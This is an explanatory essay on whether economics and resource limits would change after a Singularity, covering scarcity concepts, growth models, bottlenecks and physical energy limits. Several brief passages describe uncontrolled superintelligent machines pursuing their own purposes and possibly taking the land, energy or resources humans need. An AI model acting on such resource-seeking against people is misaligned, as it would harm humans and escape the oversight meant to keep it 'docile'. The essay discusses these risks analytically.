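# Would economics and resource limits change fundamentally after the Singularity?

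## What do Singularity, scarcity and abundance mean in this question?

The Singularity is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence to far beyond human level, with each generation of machines designing the next. Writers who take the idea seriously disagree about how it would affect economic life. Some expect machines to produce so much, so cheaply, that scarcity ends and humans and machines lose most of their reasons to fight over resources. Others expect scarcity to return in a new form or never end. They disagree partly about facts that nobody knows yet, such as how fast robots could build factories. But much of the disagreement arises because "scarcity" and "abundance" each cover several different conditions, so an argument for one can easily be mistaken for an argument for another.

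### The Singularity

The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a research lecture at IBM, predicted an "explosion" once a machine can design a better one. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Good thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

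Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than humans can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this condition in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, but many retellings omit it. It matters for the economic question because a machine that humans do not control may use its inventions for its own purposes.

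The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into an argument with explicit premises. He calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

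1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

For the step to AI, Chalmers relies mainly on the idea that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. The step to AI+ needs a method of building AI that its makers can extend. A learning algorithm probably qualifies, since somebody can usually improve it, whereas copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. The step to AI++ is Good's argument again, and it rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if, for example, a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even after endless generations, the machines would be only about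 a fifth more intelligent than at the start. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers conceded that the success of his argument may depend largely on whether the thesis holds.

He also made every step conditional on the absence of "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. He allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. By his count, about four of the 26 commentaries wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, and about seven wholeheartedly rejected it.

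The economic question is which of today's economic assumptions would still hold if a Singularity happened. A reader who thinks the event improbable can consider this without settling that dispute, much as an engineer can study how a bridge would behave in a flood that may never come.

Assuming a Singularity means assuming very capable minds, but not unlimited goods or unlimited anything else. Chalmers describes an extreme version in which machines take two years to design the next generation, which takes one year to design its successor, then six months, then three, so that infinitely many generations fit into four years. He notes that the laws of physics rule this out and that the core sense of the word does not require it. He also argues that an explosion in intelligence brings an explosion in another capacity only to the extent that the two are linked, and he finds the link more plausible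 for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. The capacity to produce goods lies somewhere on that scale, since a superintelligence might design a steel mill in a minute and then wait months for the ore and concrete.

### Scarcity

In ordinary speech, a scarce thing is rare or expensive, but economists use the word differently. Lionel Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, defined economics as the study of "human behaviour as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Howson (2004), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins’s Essay on the Nature and Significance*, notes that the book is often credited with what is still the most widely used definition of economics.

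Robbins's definition requires that a person wants more than one thing, lacks the time and means for all of them, and could put that time and those means to different uses. Someone who wants two things and has ample time and means for both has no economic problem. In Robbins's example, the people who received manna from heaven had none either, if they could neither exchange it nor keep it for later. They may have had too little manna, but they had nothing to decide. When all three conditions hold, using a resource for one end means giving up another end that someone values, and scarcity consists in this trade-off.

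A resource can be scarce without being expensive. Suppose electricity falls to a thousandth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses thirty kilowatt-hours a day then pays less than a cent a month and has no reason to switch off a lamp. But a project that needs a million billion kilowatt-hours still pays ten billion dollars, and the electricity it uses is unavailable for anything else, so electricity is still scarce. Robbins's example of a free good is air, because outside special circumstances, one person's use of a cubic foot of it requires nobody to give anything up.

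The example of the household and the project also shows that physical quantities alone cannot settle whether a good is scarce. Robbins compares a community of ascetics with a community of sybarites. The same stock of goods may be more than the ascetics can use but leave the sybarites poor. He also describes the British munitions industry on the morning of 11 November 1918. Its guns and lathes were wealth at 10.55 but an embarrassment by 11.05 because of the Armistice, although the equipment itself had not changed. Scarcity can therefore end because means grow or ends shrink, and it can return because ends grow. Robbins allows that creatures might exist with ends so limited that every good is free to them. Machines that multiply output a thousandfold would increase the supply of means, but if they also have ends of their own, the net effect on scarcity is not obvious.

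### Three meanings of abundance

In its most modest sense, "abundance" means that ordinary human wants are cheap to meet. Food, shelter and medicine would cost a person almost nothing, as a glass of clean water does in a rich city today. This condition is usually called "post-scarcity", a misleading name because people could still compete for things in limited supply, such as flats beside a park.

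Abundance can also mean that resources per mind rise, which depends on the number of minds as well as on output. If output grows a hundredfold and the number of minds grows tenfold, the average mind has ten times as much as before. If the number of minds instead grows a thousandfold, the average mind has a tenth as much as before. The average also doesn't show how resources are distributed. Resources per mind could rise while humans without property go hungry, or fall steeply while every human lives in comfort on a protected share.

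In its strongest sense, abundance means that no trade-offs remain. Air on an open hillside is abundant in this sense, because one person's breathing deprives nobody else. A whole economy would be abundant in this sense only if every agent had all it wanted of everything, including time. Robbins remarked that there are only twenty-four hours in the day, and that limit applies even to a person with unlimited money, who still cannot attend two weddings at the same hour.

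A successful argument that robots will make food nearly free would show that human wants can be met cheaply. It would not show how many resources each mind would have, and most trade-offs would remain. Concluding that nobody would have anything to fight over requires a further argument about what humans and machines would want next.

### Wants, inputs, minds and periods

That further argument depends heavily on satiation, the point at which more of a good adds little or nothing to what an agent values. Food is the standard example, because people can only eat so much. As American farms became more productive, their share of the workforce fell from about 40 per cent in 1900 to less than 2 per cent today. *What will be scarce?*, an essay by aleximas on work after automation, uses this example to show how workers move to other sectors when one sector becomes much more productive. Positional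 goods are different because their value depends on others having less of them. First place in a race is one example, since there is still only one winner if every runner doubles her speed.

Rent is income from owning something whose supply nobody can readily increase. If robots can put up buildings for next to nothing, the owner of a plot in central London can still charge for the land, perhaps more than before. aleximas suggests that the owners of land, energy and computing power may receive a great deal of income in an automated economy. This income is part of the capital share, which is the part of total income that goes to asset owners, while the labour share is the part that goes to workers.

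How much a fixed input can charge depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one good or input replaces another. It gives the percentage by which the ratio of the quantities used changes when their relative price changes by one per cent. Two brands of petrol replace each other almost perfectly, so their elasticity is very high; flour and ovens hardly replace each other at all, so theirs is close to zero. The value 1 is the dividing line:

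| Elasticity | Relative price of machine-made goods | Relative quantity bought | Their share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls 10% | rises about 5% | falls |
| 1 | falls 10% | rises about 10% | roughly unchanged |
| 2 | falls 10% | rises about 20% | rises |

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, whatever stays hard to make takes a growing share of total spending as everything else gets cheaper. At the extreme it becomes a bottleneck, an input that limits total output no matter how plentiful the other inputs are. For example, a town with plenty of flour but only one oven can make only as much bread as that oven can bake.

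Digital minds break another assumption, that the number of people changes slowly. A digital mind is an AI or an emulated human brain that runs on computers, and someone with the hardware can copy it. A firm could copy one good digital accountant ten thousand times in an afternoon, whereas raising and training a human accountant takes two decades. The subsistence cost limits this copying. It is the cost of keeping a machine mind running or a human alive. A population that grows until its typical member earns only that much is in a Malthusian state, named after the economist Thomas Malthus.

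Finally, "after the Singularity" covers a very long time, and a claim about abundance can be right for one period and wrong for another. In the early period, production still takes place mostly on Earth and grows fast. The main limit is how quickly machines can build, because a new project, such as a solar farm in an empty desert, takes little that anybody else was using. In the late period, nearby matter and energy are already in use, and further growth depends on expansion through space. By then collectors might catch most of the Sun's light, and a new project would have to take power from an old one or send machines to another star.

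### The dispute

On the post-scarcity view, machines will meet human wants at so little cost that paid work and most disputes over goods become unnecessary. Good's prediction that people need not work belongs to this view, as do older forecasts such as John Maynard Keynes's, and Chalmers counts an end to poverty among the potential benefits. Others hold that scarcity moves or returns. According to aleximas, it moves to status, exclusivity and services whose value depends on the human who provides them. Writers who think about digital minds argue that it returns because the population grows to use up whatever the machines produce. Still others expect the old conflicts to continue between more powerful parties. The Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of an intelligence explosion, thought the danger came from the human need for scarce resources rather than from malice, since a machine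 could harm people by putting the land or energy they need to another use. Humans and machines might still bargain, though Chalmers and the economist Robin Hanson disagree about how far contracts and law would protect humans. An agreement that both sides prefer to fighting can fail when nothing could hold one of them to it later, which economists call a commitment problem.

Three questions help to sort these claims: what the economy produces, in what quantity and against which physical limits; who can afford it, which depends on wages, ownership and how many minds share the total; and who has reason to fight over it. A good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next. An economy with a thousand times today's output would do humans little good if they owned none of it and could sell nothing to those who did. Even if humans owned enough to live very well, a machine that could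 always use more might gain by taking their share, unless it would lose more by fighting than the share was worth.

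## How fast could production grow, and what would hold it back?

World output has grown for two million years, mostly too slowly for anyone alive to notice. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argued that this growth came in a few eras, each with its own steady doubling time. In the round numbers he has used since, output doubled about every 100,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years under industry. Farming economies therefore grew about 100 times faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies about 67 times faster than farming ones. If a new era brought a similar jump, the world economy would double every two or three months.

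### Can a few past jumps predict the next one?

Nobody recorded output for most of this span. Hanson used 54 data points, mostly from the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred early output from population because he thought people then lived close to subsistence. The growth figure for foragers is really an estimate of their population growth.

The forecast also depends on the formula that joins the eras together. Hanson takes the ratio between successive doubling times and applies it once more to the industrial figure, with these results:

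| How the eras combine | Foraging | Farming | Industry | Next era |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 230,000 years | 860 years | 15 years | 3 weeks to 4 years |
| Eras can complement or replace each other | 224,000 years | 909 years | 6.3 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Later round numbers | 100,000 years | 1,000 years | 15 years | 2 to 3 months |

The simple sum gives a wide range because it needs an extra stage, with a doubling time of 58 years, to move smoothly from farming to industry. Repeating the small jump out of that stage gives the four-year figure. Hanson prefers the formula in the second row, whose forecasts agree closely. But there are only three of them, and one relies on comparing the growth of foraging populations with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years.

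That formula also starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never shown. Hanson explained the gap by supposing that the world was midway through a long transition, with the faster mode taking the lead around 2020. Output has not sped up in that way. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that it took from 2000 to 2019 to double. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson applies past jumps of 60-fold to 250-fold to a 15-year doubling time and expects the next era to double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Only the 6.3-year figure gives roughly the shorter range.

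Hanson checked his model against the past. Using only data up to 1900, the simple sum forecast that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The formula he prefers forecast only 22-fold. The first result is impressive, but industry was well under way by 1900, so the check shows that the model can extend an era that has already begun. Forecasting an era nobody has yet seen is much harder, and no comparable check exists for it. Hanson's claims have varied in strength. In a later version of the same paper (Hanson 2000), he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, and in the blog post *Testing My Growth Model* he called the data on the earliest eras "pretty poor".

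Others doubt that the data can support any such pattern. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence on growth before the modern period and found that one widely used set of population estimates, covering 10,000 BC to 400 BC, seems to derive from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He mainly argued against a rival to Hanson's account, the view that growth accelerates continuously as the economy gets larger, but unreliable data weaken both accounts. Garfinkel concluded that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

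Roodman has produced the most careful version of that rival account. In his model, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent, subject to random shocks. Fitted to data since 10,000 BC, the model projects that output will become infinite, with 2047 as the median date. Roodman accepts that this is physically impossible, but takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could surge or collapse. An earlier projection gives reason for caution. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar curve to world population and projected an infinite number of people on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth has instead slowed to about 1 per cent a year.

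In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman complained that Hanson's paper, like most of this literature, never systematically tests how well its curve fits. He still found it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, but he gave significant weight to the possibility that those episodes are all over. He also pointed out that, if Hanson's reasoning is carried further, an era in which the economy doubles in days would soon give way to one in which it doubles in seconds, and the infinity that Hanson wanted to avoid would return.

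Even the number of past transitions is uncertain, because it depends on the curve one fits to the data. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages. It might go from 100 to 102 to 104, for example, so its percentage growth slowly falls. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that these steps grew larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, while Hanson finds only one change over the same period. This doesn't refute Hanson's eras, because output depends on the number of people and machines as well as on productivity.

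The history is mainly useful as a warning against assuming that today's growth rate will last. A farmer in 1700 who expected output to keep doubling every thousand years would have been badly wrong, so anyone who insists today that growth will stay at 3 per cent forever has weak grounds. But we can't predict from two jumps, one of them measured from headcounts that are partly guesswork, whether there will be another or whether output would then double every two weeks or every four years. To predict that, we need an explanation of why growth would speed up.

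### Machines that make more workers

The usual argument for faster growth is that machines could replace workers. If a country doubles its factories but not its workers, output less than doubles because the new factories stand partly idle. With the same number of workers, each further factory adds less output than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns to capital. This is why a country that saves more becomes richer but does not keep growing faster.

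Now suppose that robots and computers can do everything the workers did, including building robots and computers. A second set of factories comes with its own workforce, so output doubles. Let K stand for the stock of machinery and a for the output that each unit of it produces in a year, so that total output is aK. If the owners reinvest a fraction s of output, and a fraction d of the machinery wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate

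growth rate = s × a − d.

With a = 1, s = 0.5 and d = 0.1, machinery grows by 40 per cent a year and doubles about every two years. The formula does not include the number of humans. The growth rate stays constant if technology is fixed, but rises as technology improves. If better designs raise a from 1 to 2, for example, machinery grows by 90 per cent a year and doubles about every 13 months.

In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson gives three reasons to expect this effect to be large. Factories can make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, which he thinks could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so a workforce made of computers would get cheaper at that faster rate. And a bigger computer industry would attract more research and use, which would improve computers faster still.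 Machines that do most important mental tasks about as well as humans would be enough for all of this, and a Singularity would produce far more capable machines.

Growth still depends on people saving some output instead of consuming it. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) argues that human impatience normally limits growth, since people demand a return for postponing consumption. If returns became high enough, people would want to invest nearly everything, and the limit would instead be the world's total wealth. In the formula above, raising s from 0.5 to 0.9 would double the growth rate without any new invention.

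It is harder to say how strongly existing technology speeds up further progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from an equation in which technology, A, improves at a speed of kA^r, where k is a constant and r measures the strength of this feedback. If r is 1, technology grows exponentially. If r is below 1, its percentage growth rate falls over time, and if r is above 1, technology reaches infinity in the equation at a definite date. Economists call the exponential case a "knife-edge" because it requires r to equal exactly 1. Other equations give patterns in between, such as growth that keeps accelerating without reaching infinity. Chalmers's argument for superintelligence rests on his proportionality thesis, which concerns the same feedback.

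Roodman argues that growth could accelerate even if research is already becoming less productive, with each new idea taking more scientists to find. If doubling all the machines and workers doubles output, then doubling them and also improving the technology more than doubles it. Part of the gain can go into research, which can speed up growth further. Whether growth does speed up depends on how fast research productivity falls, and nobody has measured that for research done by machines.

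*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, found that economic models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. Given near-complete automation, it judged such growth about as likely as not by the end of the century. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* likewise found no good economic reason to dismiss the possibility. The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because their predictions depend mostly on the same assumption, that machines can supply labour, the one input that used to grow slowly. The dispute is about whether machines would supply all of it.

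### What a single bottleneck can do

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones took up that dispute in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), building on the economist William Baumol's observation that spending shifts towards the industries that improve least. On this view, growth depends less on what an economy does best than on whatever is essential and hard to improve. Charles Jones has since pursued the idea under the name "weak links". *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) gives a standard example, the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because of a defective gasket and would not have been saved by better engines.

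A small formula shows how severe the effect can be. Let output Y depend on machines K and human labour L:

Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L).

Here the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, so machines and labour replace each other poorly. With K = 1 and L = 1, output is 1. Raise K to 100 and leave L alone, and output becomes 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 1.98. A hundred times as many machines have not quite doubled output. However far K rises, the term 0.5/L stays at 0.5, so output can never exceed 2. Higher elasticities give very different results:

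| Machines (K) | Elasticity 0.5, L = 1 | Elasticity 1, L = 1 | Elasticity 2, L = 1 | Any elasticity, L rises with K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 | 10,000 |

The last column shows what happens if machines can also do the work that L stands for. Suppose the economy has one unit of human labour and 100 machines, and about half of the machines work as labour. K and L are then about 50 each, and output is about 50 instead of 1.98. Another 100 machines would add another 50. The elasticity no longer matters, because K and L can both grow.

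An economy that automates nearly everything lies between these cases. If the inputs that machines can multiply have a weight of 0.99 and the remaining human input has a weight of 0.01, with the same elasticity of 0.5, output cannot exceed 100 times its starting level. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the limit is 10 times. For the same reason, dramatic progress in one industry can barely raise total output. If software has a weight of 0.02, an infinite supply of it raises output by only about 2 per cent.

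These numbers partly support both camps. Automating half the economy, or even nine-tenths of it, would give a large one-off gain, after which growth would slow again. But if the ceiling were 100 times today's output, growth would feel explosive for a long time. An economy that doubled its output every year would take more than six years to reach that ceiling, and would then produce as much in four days as it now produces in a year.

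It is uncertain how low the elasticity actually is. *Explosive growth from AI automation* notes that many bottleneck arguments need it to be lower than the values economists often report for capital and labour. But those estimates come from ordinary variation, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a hundredfold increase in one input. Some evidence does point to a low elasticity. In a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited Charles Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, although the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. An elasticity below 1 would produce this pattern.

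The elasticity may also change. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses a constant elasticity to represent how well AI and human labour complement each other, and describes this as quite simplified. Bottlenecks often depend on how the work is done. If human inspectors held up a production line, a superintelligence might redesign the product so that it needed no inspection. Legal bottlenecks can be harder to remove. If the law requires a human judge, a faster machine judge doesn't shorten the queue. *GATE* leaves such rules for future versions.

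The bottleneck argument is a strong objection to predictions of explosive growth from machines that can do most jobs. It is much weaker if the growth comes from a superintelligence with capable robots, because human labour would no longer be the fixed input, and something else would become the slowest part of the process.

### How fast could factories copy themselves?

For robots to reproduce themselves, machines would have to assemble the robots and also make the chips, motors, steel, power stations, mines and lorries needed to produce them. Talking to Patel, Trammell suggested measuring how close an industry is to this point by following each dollar of its sales down the supply chain and calculating the share that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers. For computers and electronics in the United States, this share has stayed at around 50 per cent, even though machines do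 much of the final assembly. It would be 100 per cent if no stage of production needed human labour. By this measure, he said, nothing has yet been completely automated.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated how fast robots and factories could build more of themselves. They expect AI first to direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and robots to replace those workers afterwards. They argue that, with roughly today's physical technology, the robots and factories could then reproduce themselves about once a year. Machines on the scale of living cells might eventually do so in days or weeks.

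These estimates concern machines that nobody has built, and some deserve more trust than others. The one-year figure is based on how quickly existing industrial equipment could make its own replacement if labour were free and always available. The figure of days or weeks draws on biology and the past fall in production costs, and it assumes that engineers will one day build factories that can reproduce quickly, as bacteria do. Hanson's doubling time of about two weeks would need something like those factories.

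The slowest part of the loop limits how fast production can grow. If robots can copy themselves in three months but a plant for their chips takes two years to build and start up, the number of robots may jump for a while as existing chip plants run at full capacity. After that, it cannot keep doubling every three months unless the economy builds chip plants far ahead of need or finds a faster way to build them. Even so, a doubling time of one year multiplies output about a thousandfold in ten years. Whether the doubling time is two weeks or two years would affect how much warning people get, but it would make little difference to where the economy stands after a few decades, provided that energy and materials hold out.

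### Is there any sign of it yet?

William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out what signs a takeoff should leave in ordinary economic statistics. In his model, computers and software, which he calls information capital, improve quickly while labour hardly grows. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and growth per person fades. If it is above 1, information capital accounts for a growing share of production, and growth accelerates without limit. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10 per cent a year, growth stayed unremarkable for decades, then rose extremely steeply after about 70 years.

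He then compared these predictions with American data up to about 2014:

| What an approaching singularity should show | What he found |
|---|---|
| An elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous; close to 1 |
| Faster productivity growth | No |
| A rising share of income going to capital | Yes |
| An accelerating rise in capital relative to output | No |
| A rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes |
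| Hidden gains from computing that surface in other industries | No |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth visibly takes off when capital's share of income is about 80 per cent. For the two positive results, he asked when the trends would reach the take-off level. Capital's share would reach it around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity was not near, and he kept that conclusion in the journal version, Nordhaus (2021).

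The tests are good at ruling out a takeoff that has already started, but they have a serious weakness as forecasts. They extend slow trends in a straight line to date a takeoff, which is by definition an acceleration. They also assume that the elasticity of substitution is fairly stable. If machines that could replace most workers arrived within a few years, that elasticity would change, and data ending the year before would have given little warning.

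Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* revises and extends the tests. It follows 12 indicators, three of them from Nordhaus, and updates them monthly. The researchers fit a trend to each series up to 2019 and simulate what would have followed if the series had levelled off at its 2010 value. They count a real figure above 95 per cent of the simulations as strong evidence of a transformation, and one above 80 per cent as mild evidence. They dropped the ratio of capital to output because they are unsure which way it would move. Nordhaus expected it to rise, but in an economy of self-reproducing machines each machine might produce more and more, which would make the ratio fall.

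As of 1 July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were already rising long before current AI. The method counts the continuation of such a trend since 2010 as evidence, so these results don't show a recent change. Output growth and productivity growth, the most direct measures of a takeoff, remain close to their historical averages. That rules out an economic explosion in progress in mid-2026. It can't be used to predict whether one will begin in 2030, because a loop that still needs human labour at several points would produce much the same statistics whether or not that need was about to end.

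### Cheap answers and scarce chips

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than the price of almost any other product. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, reported in 2025 that the price per token for models that reach a given score on a test had been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test.

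A finished job can cost more even when tokens get cheaper. If the price per token falls by 90 per cent, but a program that works through a problem step by step uses 30 times as many tokens, the job costs three times as much. If no earlier program could have done the job, there is no old price to compare. The cost of completing a task to a constant quality is a better measure of scarcity than the price per token, because customers want working software or a correct tax return. It is also much harder to track, because somebody has to check the work and count the cost of failed attempts.

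Meanwhile, the machines that produce the tokens have become more valuable. Patel pointed out that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, cost more to rent in 2026 than it had three years earlier, although better chips had since appeared. He said this was because smarter models make an hour of computing worth more. Trammell had described the older pattern, in which the value of a unit of computation halved every 18 months because people ran out of valuable uses for it almost as fast as chipmakers supplied more.

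Token prices can fall even while chips are scarce and their rents are rising. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and produces a million tokens in that time. Better software then lets it produce ten million equally good tokens an hour, and competition for chips pushes the rent to $2.50. A million tokens now cost 25 cents, one-eighth of the old price.

The shortages extend to the things chips need. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three large makers of memory chips, announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand to supply bigger customers in faster-growing markets. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it*, list grid connections, gas turbines, transformers and the metal gallium, of which China refines about 99 per cent, among the current constraints. They report that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity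 in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, and may need about 950 by 2030. They also cite a warning from the International Energy Agency that such bottlenecks already hold back its faster scenarios for growth. Their article is an opinion piece that moves quickly from these facts to pricing advice for business readers, but the facts fit the weak-link argument well. A company that removes one constraint on its output soon runs short of another input, whose owner collects much of the gain.

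This evidence shows that during a transition, cheap intelligence raises the value of the other inputs it needs, and that factories, power lines and mines take longer to expand than software. It supports aleximas's suggestion about the income of those who own energy and computing power, at least for the first years after a Singularity.

Today's shortages are poor evidence about the late period, because they are mostly shortages of things that people can make more of. Turbines are scarce because manufacturers need years to expand their plants and train staff. The world has enough steel for turbines, and data centres still use less than 2 per cent of its electricity. High prices also pay for the expansion that later lowers them, and self-reproducing factories would shorten the wait. Falling token prices are also a poor guide, because they reflect improvements in chips and software that may have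 much further to go or may reach limits of their own. Once machines can build turbines, chips and factories as fast as needed, the remaining constraints are the energy and matter within reach and the time it takes to reach more, and none of these has a market price today.

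## Which physical limits would remain?

Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts (2×10^13) of power. If that kept doubling, it would reach a series of physical limits. The limits differ enormously in watts, but repeated doubling would close the gaps between them in far less time than their sizes suggest. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) estimates the starlight figures in the last two rows of this table.

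| Level of energy use | Watts | Doublings from today | Years at 2% growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat equals 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2×10^15 | 6 | 210 | 6 |
| All the sunlight that falls on Earth | 1.7×10^17 | 13 | 460 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8×10^26 | 44 | 1,550 | 44 |
| All the starlight of the Milky Way | 4×10^37 | 81 | 2,830 | 81 |
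| The starlight of every galaxy within reach | 4×10^46 | 111 | 3,870 | 111 |

One doubling a year is roughly the pace Hadshar and Davidson thought robot factories could reach with today's physical technology. The dates in the last two rows are impossible to meet, because light takes tens of thousands of years to cross the Milky Way.

### Heat on Earth

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's petrol warms the engine, the brakes and the air, and a data centre turns practically all its electricity into warm air or water. Earth absorbs about 1.2×10^17 watts of sunlight, or 240 watts per square metre averaged over its surface, and sends the same amount back to space as infrared light. Six doublings of energy use would raise waste heat to about 1 per cent of the absorbed sunlight, or 2.4 watts per square metre. That would warm the planet about as much as the carbon dioxide people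 have added to the air (about 2.3 watts per square metre), or about two-thirds as much as all the added greenhouse gases together (about 3.5 watts per square metre).

A body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so Earth would need to warm by only about 0.6 °C to shed 1 per cent more heat. Feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, would eventually raise the warming to nearly 2 °C. After six more doublings, waste heat would equal about two-thirds of the absorbed sunlight, and the planet would warm by more than 30 °C even without feedbacks.

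This limit applies to nuclear power, fossil fuels and power beamed down from satellites. It hardly applies to solar panels on the ground, since most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. But an economy that relied on them would cover the farms and forests with panels long before the second row of the table, where it would run out of sunlight.

If an economy that doubled every year stayed on Earth, its waste heat would harm the climate within a decade. Moving industry to space removes most of this problem, because a factory in orbit can radiate its heat directly into space. At 300 K, or 27 °C, a radiator sheds about 460 watts per square metre, so one the size of Denmark could get rid of all the heat humanity produces now. Goods sent down to Earth would still bring some heat, because an object falling from low orbit releases about as much energy per kilogram as burning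 a litre of petrol. But each of today's eight billion people could receive some 400 kilograms of goods a day from orbit before this heat reached 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Waste heat therefore limits how much industry can stay on Earth, but would do little to limit living standards there.

### Collecting the Sun's output

Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so leaving the planet would greatly increase the energy available. Shared equally among today's population, the Sun's output would give each person over 2,000 times as much energy as all humanity uses now, though each share would shrink as the number of minds grew. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year would need all of the Sun's output in about 1,550 years, and one doubling every year would need it in 44.

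Sunlight is only part of the energy nearby. Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into starlight, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent. Even if engineers could turn mass into energy with no loss, after another 44 doublings the economy would use up the equivalent of the Sun's whole mass in less than a year.

To use the Sun's full output, machines would have to surround it with collectors. People call such a structure a Dyson sphere, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who described it in 1960. A solid shell would not be stable, so the more realistic designs use a swarm of separate collectors in orbit. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated how fast machines could build one out of the planet Mercury. In their design, thin mirrors focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells, which beam power back to Mercury to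 launch the material for more mirrors. They assume full automation and that:

- the work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury;
- collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful energy;
- a tenth of that energy goes into launching material, and the rest into processing it or into losses;
- machines take five years to turn the material into collectors in the right orbit;
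- half of the planet's material is suitable.

On these assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days, removing most of its mass in the last four years.

The schedule is short because collectors power the launch of material for more collectors. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector delivers about 3,000 watts, of which 300 go into launching. That is enough to launch about a tonne of material a year. Half of it is usable, and a square metre of mirror takes about 4 kilograms, so each square metre of collector can launch the material for more than 100 others every year. The speed of the project therefore depends mainly on the five years of processing. If processing took ten years, the whole project would take a little less than twice as long.

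There would be enough energy to take Mercury apart, but waste heat may be a problem. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post that criticises the estimate, refers to this problem in its title. Launching most of the planet in four years takes about 10^22 watts. If 1 per cent of that turned into heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 2,400 K to radiate it away, which is above iron's melting point of about 1,800 K. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that cooling the core could be a concern, but they add no time for it.

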